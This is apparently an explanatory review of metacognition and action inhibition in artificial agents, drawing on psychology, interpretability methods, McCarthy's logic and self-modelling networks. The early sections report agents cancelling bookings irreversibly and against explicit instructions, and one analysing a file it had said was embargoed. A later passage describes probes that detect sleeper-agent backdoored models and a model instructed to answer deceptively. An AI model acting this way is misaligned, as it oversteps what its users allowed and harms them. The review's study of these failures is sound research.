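# How artificial agents represent their own mental states and hold back their own actions

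## What does it mean for an agent to represent itself and to hold back an action?

An artificial agent is a computer program that carries out a task by choosing actions, such as sending a message, editing a file or moving a robot arm. Some agents carry information about their own condition, such as how sure they are of an answer, what goal they are working towards or what they are about to do. Some can also hold back an action they were about to take. The first ability should support the second, since an agent that registers its own uncertainty can stop before it makes a mistake, provided that this information affects what it does. That effect is hard to establish in today's agents. Most run on large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and engineers do not usually write a mechanism for self-monitoring or restraint into them by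 hand.

Suppose a traveller tells a travel program to cancel the outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The program should look for the seat first, since it may not be able to undo a cancellation. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. In its tests, leading language models cancelled the flight first, found no suitable seat, and then told the traveller that the rebooking had failed. In one test case, the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and seven of the seventeen models cancelled the flight before pointing this out.

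Just before the program cancels, it has no information about the new seat. This lack of information is an internal state, a condition inside the agent that affects its behaviour, and it exists whether or not the program represents it. To represent the state, the program needs some element that differs depending on whether it has checked for a seat. If the program also uses that element to predict or control its own behaviour, it has a very small self-model. A self-report is a statement about the state, such as "I have not confirmed that a seat is available". The program acts on the state if it searches for a seat before cancelling.

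Any of these can occur without the others. If a programmer has fixed the order "search, then cancel" in the code, the program acts correctly without representing its own ignorance. A language model may produce the sentence about the unconfirmed seat only because travel agents in its training text often write such sentences. A plausible self-report that was not caused by the state it describes is a confabulation. A true report may also have no effect on what the agent does. In another of the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 stated that a file was confidential and under embargo, then wrote the analysis of it anyway.

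### Monitoring and control

Psychologists had a vocabulary for this gap long before language models existed. To describe how people supervise their own learning and remembering, Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognition into an object-level, which does the work (memorising a word, say), and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. In monitoring, information passes from the object-level to the meta-level and updates the model. In control, information passes the other way and starts, continues or ends an action at the object-level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. From here on, "metacognition" means monitoring one's own cognitive states and using the result to control one's behaviour.

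Control gives a system no information about the object-level, just as speaking into a handset tells the speaker nothing. A system that regulates itself therefore needs monitoring as a separate component. Nelson and Narens describe mechanisms that have only one of the two. One with control but no monitoring gets no feedback on its commands, like the travel program with the fixed order. A "spylike" mechanism has monitoring but no control, like a program that registers the missing seat check and cancels anyway.

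Even a complete loop can work badly. A student preparing for an exam studies each item until she judges that she knows it well enough. Nelson and Leonesio told students to keep studying each item until they were sure of recalling it. The students acted on their own judgement, but it was far too favourable, and they later recalled only 49% of the items.

Nelson and Narens treated introspective reports as data to explain rather than as descriptions of the mind, much as a specialist in optics studies the telescope itself, including its distortions, instead of trusting it to show the sky as it is. This approach suits machines well, because we can ask what produces a program's statements about itself, how accurate they are and what they influence. These questions are about function, and none of the experiments on artificial agents settles whether a system has experiences. Even a system that monitors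 and controls itself very well could leave that question open.

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, applied the framework to 20 language models. After each multiple-choice answer, the model had to keep the answer or withdraw it. The measure is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn, so zero means that withdrawals were unrelated to correctness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 39 percentage points. Five models kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although nearly all of them were correct. Cacioli describes the five models that kept nearly all their answers as consistent with monitoring without control. They are, but a model that did no monitoring would score the same, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

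### Four ways of holding back

Control can end an action, among other things, and the same outward restraint can come about in different ways. In their review *Intentional inhibition in human action*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2012) give the example of someone who has written an angry email to a boss, is about to click "Send", and holds back. They distinguish this from an early decision not to write at all, which needs only the ordinary process of choosing what to do. Holding back at the last moment also requires a process that blocks an action already in preparation.

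In the early case, the travel program reads the request, determines that it must find a seat first, and never forms an intention to cancel, so it has nothing to suppress. In the late case, the program decides to cancel and prepares the command but does not send it. A third case is stopping partway through an action that takes several steps. If the program is cancelling a trip with four flights and stops after the second, two reservations are already gone, so stopping limits the damage but does not fully prevent it.

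Sometimes the reason to stop comes from outside the agent, as when the traveller types "wait" or the airline's system returns an error. Obeying such a signal takes less self-knowledge than the other cases, because the agent does not need to have learned anything about itself. Even so, agents do not always obey. Liu and colleagues gave models a travel task with the instruction "do not cancel unless traveler verification succeeds", and made the verification tool fail every time. GPT-5 refused to cancel after trying the tool four times, but GPT-5.5 cancelled after five failed attempts.

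The outside signal differs from the other three cases in where the stop comes from, while those three differ from one another in when it comes. The categories overlap because an outside signal can also come at different times, either before the agent has prepared anything or when the action is half finished. *"Don't" versus "Won't"* (2014), a review, accordingly treats intentionality and timing as separate dimensions of inhibition, alongside how specific the inhibition is and what kind of action it stops. Inhibition here means preventing, cancelling or interrupting any action that the agent would otherwise take. A veto is inhibition that the agent itself starts, against an action it has already prepared. Abstention is the outcome of declining to answer or act when that was an available option, however the agent came to decline.

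Psychologists use two standard tasks to separate early from late stopping, which Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026) review in *Has stopping stopped making sense?* In a go/no-go task, each trial shows either a signal to press a button or a signal not to, so a person can refrain from the start. In a stop-signal task, every trial begins with the signal to press, and on some trials a stop signal follows after a short, varying delay. The usual account of the second task is that a "go" process races a "stop" process, and whichever finishes first determines whether the person presses the button.

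A task designed to elicit inhibition does not guarantee that participants inhibit anything, though. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, point out that people who may choose freely whether to inhibit can simply decide in advance not to act, which leaves no action to inhibit. To discourage this, they instructed participants to press as fast as possible on 43% of trials and paid them three pence whenever they beat their own earlier average. Recording muscle activity is a more direct check, because it can show that an action started even when no button press followed. Weber and colleagues describe how, on some successful stop trials, the finger muscle begins to contract and then stops contracting before the button moves, typically about 160 milliseconds after the stop signal in healthy young adults.

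A travel program that does not cancel raises the same question, since it may never have decided to cancel, or it may have decided to and then held back. Researchers cannot record muscle activity in a program, but they can read every number it computes.

### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The model uses the last layer's vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The numbers that the network computes along the way are called activations. They change with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

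Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, set out the arithmetic. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so that the vector at "rebook" can take in something from "cancel". A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. If hₖ is the vector after layer k, and Aₖ and Mₖ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

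hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Aₖ + Mₖ

and therefore

hₖ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + … + (Aₖ + Mₖ).

This running sum is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, so what an early layer adds can remain available to all later layers. Because the layers' contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or insert one and let the rest of the computation continue.

A language model acts on the world through tool calls, which are pieces of output in a fixed format that outside software reads and executes. To cancel a flight, the model writes the name of the cancelling tool and the booking number, token by token. The different kinds of holding back therefore happen at fairly definite points in this process. Before the first token of the call appears, a prepared cancellation would be a pattern in the activations that leads to the call. The model could still break off while writing the call. Once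 the call is complete, only the outside software can stop the cancellation.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one piece of information in activations. To build one for the travel program, a researcher would run the program on several thousand bookings, record the residual stream just before the cancellation, and label each recording by whether the program had searched for a seat. The usual type, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the recording by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total sorts new recordings correctly, the residual stream contains the information in a form that is easy to extract.

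Probes can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid's team built to catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The team took the average difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, then measured how far other activations lay along that direction. This score separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly (above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%). That is good enough for an alarm, but it doesn't show that the model uses this direction when it misbehaves.

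A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model's decisions. Runs in which the travel program has searched for a seat also contain more text, and a probe might pick up the length. *Before the Choice* (2026) raises a more general difficulty. In a deterministic model the input fixes all the activations, so strictly they cannot contain any new information, and a probe has to be compared with what one could reconstruct from the input alone. A model can also carry a fact that it fails to use. When the models in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time in one condition, which is 37 times chance.

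To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it. Steering does this by adding a vector v to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v as the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, such as requests that a model refuses and requests that it carries out. Adding or removing the direction from this example can strongly change how often a model refuses, which is evidence that the direction influences refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector may alter several things at once, and that a vector that works for one model or task may fail for another.

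Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal values with values from another run of the same model. As *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the method, the researcher prepares a "clean" and a "corrupted" input that differ in one controlled respect, runs the model on the corrupted input, and replaces the residual stream at one layer with the values from the clean run. If the clean behaviour returns, that layer matters to it. Repeating this at each layer shows where patching restores the behaviour. For the travel program, the clean transcript could include a search that found a seat, and the corrupted one an uninformative reply of the same length. If the program cancels after the first and holds off after the second, but patching a middle layer makes it cancel after the second as well, then the difference that governs the decision passes through that layer. This result applies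 only to those two transcripts and that measure of behaviour; *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites methodological work showing that other choices can change the results considerably. A negative result is also weak evidence, since a network can store the same information in several places and work without one of them.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information a probe reads from a model can differ from the information the model uses to answer. They took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a second network to split the model's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The two top-16 lists shared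 two features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. They tested only one model on one task, but the ordering held when they repeated the test on fresh samples. The flips did not make the model more honest. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and 4 changed the other way, so the features influenced the answer without determining whether it was correct.

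Interventions can also mislead. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the parts of the image that showed the objects, yet patching those parts no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the same parts flipped the prediction, even though probes found little there about the count. Patching showed which parts affected the prediction, but not what information they carried. To say that the travel program holds back because it registers the missing seat check, one would need a probe that reads "not checked" somewhere in the network and evidence that changing that reading at the same place makes the program cancel.

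## How can an agent be given a model of itself?

A designer who writes a self-model into an agent by hand knows where the program stores it and which other parts of the program read it, so nobody needs a probe to find it. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence, spent much of his career on what such a self-model should contain. Later researchers had machines learn models of their own bodies or of their own internal activity. Learning saves the designer work, but it brings back the question of whether the machine uses the model.

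### Self-knowledge written as sentences

McCarthy wanted machines to store their knowledge as sentences of mathematical logic and to choose actions by reasoning from those sentences. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), he uses "consciousness" narrowly to mean the part of a robot's memory that holds the sentences it can currently reason with. New conclusions push older sentences out of this part into the main memory.

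Some of these sentences describe the robot's surroundings. Others describe the robot itself, including the state of its power supply, its goals, its intentions, how it arrived at a belief and which actions are open to it. Since the robot acts when it infers that it should, a sentence about itself can change its behaviour just as a sentence about its surroundings can. The design therefore connects monitoring to control, although a sentence that no inference uses would have no effect.

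*Mental Situation Calculus* (McCarthy, 1986) adapts McCarthy's situation calculus, a logical notation for actions and their effects, to describe how a robot's knowledge changes. In the original notation, a situation s is a snapshot of the world, and result(e, s) is the situation that follows when event e happens in s. The adapted version also covers beliefs, goals and intentions. Its events include drawing an inference, making an observation and setting a goal, and believes(p, s) means the agent believes sentence p in mental situation s.

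Suppose that the travel program has two beliefs in situation s₀:

believes(Full, s₀)

believes(Full → NoRebooking, s₀)

The next departure is full, and if it is full, the program cannot rebook the traveller. The program does not yet believe NoRebooking, because McCarthy's notation allows an agent to believe some sentences without believing everything that follows from them. Drawing the conclusion is an event, and it produces a new situation:

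s₁ = result(infer, s₀)

believes(NoRebooking, s₁)

A program that cancels the old flight in s₀ has all the information it needs but has not yet combined it. The notation lets a designer state when the program must draw an inference, for example before any step that it cannot undo. In the unfinished draft *Mental situations*, McCarthy (1988) also has the program record its failures. If it tries to apply a rule of inference that does not fit, the new situation contains a sentence stating that the attempt failed, which later reasoning can use.

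Ignorance is harder to represent than knowledge. If a robot has to telephone someone and has the number in its memory, or can work out how to get it, ordinary deduction will usually show this. To conclude that it does not know the number, the robot must show that no chain of reasoning from its memory leads to one, and a long, unsuccessful search does not show this. A proof that the number does not follow would also prove that the memory contains no contradiction, because every sentence follows from a contradictory set of sentences. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

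McCarthy's solution is to prove a weaker claim, that if the memory is consistent, Mary's telephone number does not follow from it. Gödel had applied the same method to set theory. Suppose the memory holds Mary's address and employer, but no sentence connecting either with her telephone number. If some possible state of the world makes all the sentences in memory true, they stay true when the last digit of her number is changed. The memory is then compatible with at least two numbers and cannot determine which is right. To argue this way, the robot has to inspect its memory as a whole and establish what is not in it. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) expects robots to need such conclusions often, because they are a reason to look for information elsewhere. A travel program with this ability could establish that its memory does not determine whether a seat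 is free, and search before cancelling.

A robot may also need to know how far it can trust its own monitoring. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, gives the example of a machine that knows the following about its battery:

(∀s′)(LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′)))

A machine can store in memory the sentence "Whenever the battery is low, the machine will be aware of it." It can then infer from the absence of a warning that the battery is not low. If a sensor has broken, the machine should instead believe the negation of the sentence, which does not support that inference.

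In the 2004 notes, McCarthy also considered how one program could supervise another. In his example, one program drives a car, and a clock regularly interrupts it so that a higher-level program can read and change its state. Ordinary hardware already allows this, but he thought the software would need programming-language features that nobody had yet designed. He also pointed out that a program can have far more access to itself than a person can, since a designer can make every part of its memory readable. This is also true of a neural network, although reading several thousand activations does not by itself give the program a sentence such as "the battery is low".

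These were proposals, with fragments of the logic worked out. McCarthy wrote in 1995 that no program yet had this kind of consciousness, though some had components of it.

### Having choices and knowing about them

For McCarthy, one of the most useful things that a robot could know about itself was which actions it could take. In an essay on free will for robots, McCarthy (2000) separates the choices that an agent has from its knowledge of them. He writes the choices as a set,

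Poss(P, s) = {x | Can(P, x, s)},

which contains everything that agent P can bring about in situation s. What P can do depends mainly on its place in the world, so even a very simple machine can have choices.

He demonstrates this with three small machines that send each other numbers. All three start in state 0. At each step, machine 2 updates its state by the rule

a₂(t+1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t),

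where s₁ and s₃ are the signals from machines 1 and 3. By their own rules, machine 1 begins by sending 2 and machine 3 begins by sending 0, so machine 2 goes from state 0 to state 2. Its state never decreases, so it will never be in state 1. To find out what machine 1 *can* do, McCarthy disconnects its output and asks what other signals in its place would achieve. A signal of 1 at the start would have put machine 2 in state 1. Machine 1 therefore can put machine 2 in state 1, but won't. Machine 3 cannot, since machine 2 receives 2 from machine 1 whatever machine 3 sends. All three machines are fully deterministic, and none of them represents anything about its options.

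Knowing about one's choices takes more internal structure. A typical chess program generates the legal moves, scores them one at a time and plays the one with the highest score. It does not consider the properties of the set of moves as a whole. A human player does, and may call a position cramped because it offers few moves that are not disastrous. A robot that reasoned this way might conclude that it has too few options and act to have more next time. McCarthy's other examples include a person who can put off choosing a university because every option will still be open next year, and an agent that asks whether it can reverse the decision it has just made. The travel program's knowledge of its choices would include the fact that cancelling a flight removes an option and searching for a seat does not.

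McCarthy thought that "I can, but I won't" required very little machinery, and he formalised it in a few lines. If an action is possible, the agent can reach the situation that results from it. A further rule determines what the agent will not do:

Can(Result(a, s), s) ∧ Result(a′, s) <good Result(a, s) → ¬WillDo(a′, s)

Here <good means "is less good than". The agent will not do action a′ if it can get a better result by action a. It thus represents a′ as an option and declines it. This restraint comes early, because the agent compares the results before it prepares any action.

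While the robot deliberates, it treats its own outputs as free variables. *Concepts of Logical AI* (McCarthy, 2000) explains that it leaves out the process by which it is deciding. This is reasonable, since the robot has not yet computed what it will do, but a program that tends to cancel too early could not discover that tendency from a list of its options. It would need a model of how it actually decides. McCarthy's essay on free will gives an example of this kind, a chess player who knows that he often falls for knight forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and needs to think longer in such positions.

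### Robots that learn the shape of their bodies

A designer's description of an agent can become false. A robot told that it has four working legs, for example, will plan badly after one breaks. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson worked on this problem with a robot that inferred a model of its own body. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) reports that the robot learned its shape from how its sensor readings related to its motor commands, then used the model to recover from a change in its structure.

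An agent can learn a model of itself by repeatedly acting, comparing the result with the model's prediction, and revising the model. Suppose a four-legged robot has two candidate models of itself, one with four whole legs and one in which the front left leg has lost its lower half. The robot sends a command to its motors, records how far its body tilts, and computes the tilt each model predicts for that command. If the whole-legged model predicts 2 degrees, the short-legged model predicts 15 and the sensor reads 14, the robot keeps the second model and adjusts it to fit the reading more closely. The robot learns most from movements for which the models' predictions differ. Raising a back leg, for example, might produce the same tilt under both models and so wouldn't help the robot choose between them. Once a model predicts well, the robot can use it to test ways of walking before moving its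 real legs. If the readings stop matching the predictions, the robot has reason to revise its model again.

Such a robot uses its self-model to choose its movements, so an error in the model will show in how it walks. Lipson's group later developed models that a robot can use for many tasks, and visual models of a robot's shape. Tomaszewski notes that this work showed robots can acquire models of their bodies without a designer describing how the parts move. The models cover the robot's limbs and joints but not its goals or confidence.

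### Networks that predict their own activations

A neural network has no limbs, but it does have activations, and researchers can train it to predict them. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, did this with small networks whose main job was to sort images or texts into categories. They enlarged the last layer so that it gave two kinds of output, the category and a predicted value for each activation in a chosen part of the network. Training then minimised a combined loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing:

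L = w_c L_c + w_s · (1/n) Σᵢ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

L_c is the usual loss for wrong categories. The sum compares each of the n true activations aᵢ with its prediction âᵢ, and the weights w_c and w_s set the relative importance of the two tasks.

Training can reduce the second term by changing either the prediction or the activation. If an activation is 3 and its prediction is 2.5, the error shrinks when the prediction rises or the activation falls. Both depend on the network's weights, and the loss doesn't favour either change. Premakumar and colleagues therefore expected training to make the network's activity simpler, and so easier to predict. Without the loss for wrong categories, every activation could settle at a constant value, which would be perfectly predictable but useless for recognising anything.

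They used two measures of complexity. One was the spread of the weights in the last layer, because a network with many weights close to zero makes little use of many of its inputs and has fewer effective parameters. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which roughly measures how many independent changes to the weights would make a trained network worse at its task. A lower RLCT means that the weights can change in more ways without harming performance. Before taking either measurement, the researchers deleted the self-prediction outputs so that the networks they compared had the same structure.

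In the most thorough experiment, networks with a single hidden layer of 64 to 512 units learned to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers tried five settings for the emphasis on self-prediction, from 1 to 50, and trained each version ten times. Self-prediction narrowed the spread of the networks' weights and lowered the RLCT, and increasing the emphasis generally lowered the RLCT further. Accuracy barely changed. The exceptions were the networks with 64 or 128 hidden units at the two highest settings, where self-prediction interfered so much that the networks often failed to learn the digits and RLCT values became meaningless.

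The same pattern appeared in a larger network that classified small colour photographs. Self-prediction narrowed the spread of its weights, though not steadily as the emphasis on self-prediction grew. The RLCT fell with each increase. In a third network, which judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, both complexity measures fell and accuracy rose slightly. The RLCT is hard to estimate, and Premakumar and colleagues chose the settings for the estimate partly by looking at curves, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

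A network trained in this way accurately predicts its own activations, which meets a minimal definition of a self-model. But in the digit and film-review networks, the last layer receives as input the activations it has to predict, so it could in principle predict them perfectly by copying them. The network also outputs these predictions alongside the category without using them itself, so the researchers could remove them after training without changing any classification.

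The benefit therefore comes from training, not from monitoring while the network runs. This makes self-prediction a form of regularisation, as Premakumar and colleagues note. Regularisation is the general name for methods that push a network towards simpler solutions. Their comparison networks had no extra task, so the experiments cannot show whether self-prediction matters or whether another prediction task would simplify a network just as well.

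Premakumar and colleagues also suggest that a network which has made itself easier to predict should be easier for other networks to predict too, and might therefore cooperate better.

### Networks that predict their own attention

Experiments on attention have tested this idea. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton and a co-author of the study of self-prediction, has proposed that the brain contains an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention that helps to control it. He also proposes that people use this model to understand what others are attending to. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) summarises several earlier studies in which an artificial agent steered a spotlight of visual attention. The agents steered it better when they had a model that tracked and predicted the state of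 their attention.

Farrell and colleagues used transformers that classify images, with an architecture adapted from Liu, Bolotta, Zhu and Bengio (2023). In such a network, attention scores determine how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch. The version with a schema passes the result of this attention to an additional module. One set of layers uses the module's output to predict the network's final attention, and another uses the same output to change that attention by setting some scores to zero. The prediction itself does not determine which scores are set to zero. In training, the main task counted for 95% of the loss and the prediction of attention for 5%.

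The first experiment tested whether networks could recognise each other's attention. A "sending" network classified images, and the researchers saved its attention scores. They kept each record in two versions, one intact and one with the scores shuffled. A "receiving" network, which had also learned to classify images, then had to learn which records were intact. Only its last few layers could still change. Guessing would give 50%, and the average scores were:

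| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema in the sender helped much more than one in the receiver, which helped mostly when the sender had one too. Farrell and colleagues conclude that a schema makes a network easier for others to read, as the work on self-prediction had suggested. The schema did not make the networks better at classifying images, and in a second experiment it did not help them learn a new image task. This counts against the idea that the additional module simply makes a network better at learning anything.

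Another possible explanation is that shuffling is easier to detect in records with a regular pattern of zeros. The schema networks' saved attention had already passed through layers that set some scores to zero, and the networks without a schema had no such layers. Separating the two explanations would require networks that set scores to zero without learning to predict their attention.

In a third experiment, two networks took turns colouring the pixels of an image and shared a reward:

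R = 0.5 × (newly coloured pixels) / (1 + 1.7 × (pixels that both chose))

Neither network could see what its partner was about to choose, so avoiding overlap required some prediction. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without schemas. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually coloured more pixels per turn, while its partner continued to colour few. Farrell and colleagues take this to mean that the network without a schema had learned to predict its partner, but its partner had not learned to predict it. If they are right, much of the benefit of a network's self-model went to its partner.

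### Learning by switching parts off

A network can predict an activation without learning what that activation does. Tomaszewski tried to teach a system these effects through a method he calls self-interventional learning. Whereas the robot with the damaged leg learned from moving its body, this system disables some of its own components, measures how its output changes, and learns to predict the effects of interventions it has not yet carried out.

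For the main tests, Tomaszewski built a circuit of 24 components whose roles he knew and the learning system did not. Three components were critical. Others formed redundant pairs, in which either member could do the work alone, or synergistic pairs, which worked only while both members were active. The rest included some that a standby copy could replace and some that did little or nothing. The cost of an intervention I was the average squared change in the circuit's output probability, divided by that output's normal variance:

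C(I) = E[(p₀ − p_I)²] / Var(p₀)

For two components i and j, the system can then compute how far the cost of losing both differs from the sum of the separate costs:

J(i, j) = C({i, j}) − C({i}) − C({j})

If disabling either component alone does almost no harm but disabling both does a lot, J is large and positive, and the pair is redundant. J is negative for a synergistic pair, because once one component is disabled, disabling the other does no further harm.

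The system ranked the critical components perfectly, but so did much simpler methods, such as looking at the size of the weights. It was far better than simple addition at finding redundant pairs, with an average precision (a score from 0 to 1) of 0.54 against 0.01. It failed to find synergistic pairs, and it got the sign of their interaction right in only 18% of cases. Its predictions improved with more experience of itself. When Tomaszewski increased the number of pairs it could test from 4 to 56, its average error on untested pairs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148.

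Tomaszewski then tested whether the system's knowledge affected what it did. In each trial, the system had to disable one of six pairs of components while doing as little harm as possible. The score was 0 for the best available choice and 1 for the worst. With the same learned self-model, the system averaged 0.38 when it chose at random and 0.26 when it chose the pair it predicted would be least harmful to disable. Since only the use of the model differed, the improvement must have come from acting on it. In a separate control, he shuffled the measurements of harm among the pairs before the system learned from them, and its prediction error rose from 0.014 to 0.074.

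Overall, the self-model still did only about as well as a simple policy that stored the effect of disabling each component alone and added the two effects for each pair. Most pairs in the circuit did not interact, so adding their effects gave nearly the right answer. The self-model helped mainly in trials with redundant pairs, where addition gives the wrong answer.

Tomaszewski had earlier tried a related method on image classifiers, using predictions about damage to decide which parts of a network to reinforce. On pictures of clothing, accuracy after damage was 0.55 percentage points higher with this method than with a direct search allowed to test the same number of repairs. On colour photographs, with a different type of network and 82 repetitions, the advantage was 0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables units during training, beat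 the method there by more than 4 points.

The phrase "experimenting on themselves" also fits the circuit experiments only on a broad reading of "themselves". The circuit was fixed, and a separate statistical model, built from decision trees, learned from the results of the interventions. This model did not decide which pairs to test. A formula fixed in advance mostly determined them in the experiment on the components' roles, and a random ordering mostly did in the later experiments. The arrangement resembles McCarthy's, in which a higher-level program reads and changes a lower-level one, and it counts as self-knowledge only if the circuit and the model are taken together. The combined system also learned only averages over many inputs. It could predict how much losing a component would harm the circuit's performance, but it had no information about how the circuit was processing the current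 input, such as how close it was to giving a different answer.

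## How can an agent cancel an action it is about to take?

To cancel an action it is about to take, an agent needs more than a self-model. It also needs a process that counteracts the action and finishes in time to stop it.

### A race between going and stopping

Researchers use the stop-signal task to measure how long people take to stop a button press. The race model of this task assumes that neither the go process nor the stop process changes the speed of the other. If the stop signal follows the signal to press after a delay D, and the stop process takes a time S, stopping is complete at D + S. The press escapes if the go process finishes earlier. With G for the go time,

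P(escape) = P(G < D + S)

Suppose that a person's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 ms and a standard deviation of 100 ms, and that the stop process always takes 200 ms:

| Stop delay | Stopping complete | Presses that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 400 ms | 16% |
| 300 ms | 500 ms | 50% |
| 400 ms | 600 ms | 84% |

At the shortest delay, the person fails to stop only when the go process is at least one standard deviation faster than average. At the longest, they fail unless the go process is among the slowest 16%. The person stops equally fast at every delay, but fails more often at longer delays because the signal comes later.

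Researchers have to infer S because a successful stop produces no movement to time. *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Wiecki and Frank, 2018) uses a standard procedure that lengthens the delay by 20 ms after each successful stop and shortens it by 20 ms after each failure. The delay settles where half of the presses escape. At that delay, stopping finishes at the median go time, so in the example S = 500 − 300 = 200 ms. The model also predicts that escaped presses will be faster than usual, because only fast ones escape. With a delay of 300 ms, they would average about 420 ms. Escaped presses are also faster than usual in real experiments.

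The stop process starts when the signal arrives, and it takes the same time whether the go process has barely begun or almost finished. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is control without monitoring. It is enough for an agent, including a language model agent, to obey a stop signal from outside if the signal comes early enough.

### Stopping one movement or all of them

Wiecki and Frank simulated how the brain could run such a race, using eye movements as the example. Their network models parts of the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select movements. One output area of the basal ganglia constantly suppresses the area that launches eye movements, so a planned movement happens only if something lifts the suppression.

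Each possible movement has its own "Go" and "NoGo" units. The Go units lift the suppression of that movement, and the NoGo units strengthen that suppression. This lets the network stop one movement while allowing another. A separate pathway through the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure in the basal ganglia, strengthens the suppression of every movement at once.

The network uses both mechanisms in a task where it must look away from a target that appears on one side. Strong connections immediately start a plan to look towards the target. A slower part of the frontal cortex combines the target's position with the instruction and starts a plan to look the other way. When both plans are active, a conflict detector excites the subthalamic nucleus, which holds back both movements. During this pause, the frontal cortex activates the NoGo units for looking towards the target and the Go units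 for looking away.

On 15% of these trials, the instruction took effect too late and the network looked at the target. These errors were faster than the correct responses, as they are in people and monkeys. When Wiecki and Frank sped up the processing of the instruction, the fast errors disappeared, so the model reproduces real behaviour only if deliberate control lags behind habit.

For the stop-signal task, the model has an added area on the right side of the frontal cortex that responds to the stop signal and excites the subthalamic nucleus. This suppresses all movements quickly but briefly. A slower signal to the NoGo units for the planned movement then keeps that movement suppressed. The subthalamic nucleus responded about equally strongly whether or not the network stopped. When the network failed to stop, the Go units had already lifted the suppression of the movement, so failures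 came mainly from variation in the go process. Raising the level of dopamine, which favours the Go units, made ordinary responses faster but barely changed the stop time. Weakening the connection to the subthalamic nucleus made stopping slower, so in this model acting too quickly and stopping too slowly have different causes.

Wiecki and Frank checked whether activity in each area rose and fell at the right moments, but not whether it matched brain recordings exactly. They also wrote the task rules into the network by hand, so the model does not explain how a brain selects the right rule. Its conflict detector is still a simple case of metacognition, because it responds to a condition inside the network. The detector makes the network wait when two incompatible plans are active at once, without needing to represent which plan is correct.

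### Overriding a habit

*Executive attention, task selection and attention-based learning* (Garforth, McHale and Meehan, 2006) describes a simulated robot with a neural control system based on a theory by the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice. In this theory, a situation can trigger several learned behaviours at once, each with a strength that depends on the surroundings and the agent's needs. For example, food triggers eating more strongly in a hungry agent. If two of the behaviours are incompatible, a process called contention scheduling selects between them, and this process is enough to control habits.

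A supervisory attention system intervenes when a monitor detects that the winning habit differs from the behaviour the agent intended. The system can then temporarily weaken the habit and strengthen the intended behaviour. Suppose a robot intends to search a room, but nearby food triggers eating with a strength of 0.7, and searching has only 0.5. If the system shifts 0.2 from eating to searching, searching wins. The system only biases the competition, so a strong enough habit could still win. When the agent has no suitable plan, the system can instead strengthen a default behaviour, or weaken all intended behaviours and let the surroundings determine what the agent does.

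Unlike the stop process in the race model, this system has to represent both what the robot is doing and what it intended to do. Garforth and colleagues added a form of learning that makes deliberate actions more automatic over time, so they need less supervision. When they disabled parts of the system, the robot's behaviour went wrong in ways that resembled the symptoms of disorders of executive attention.

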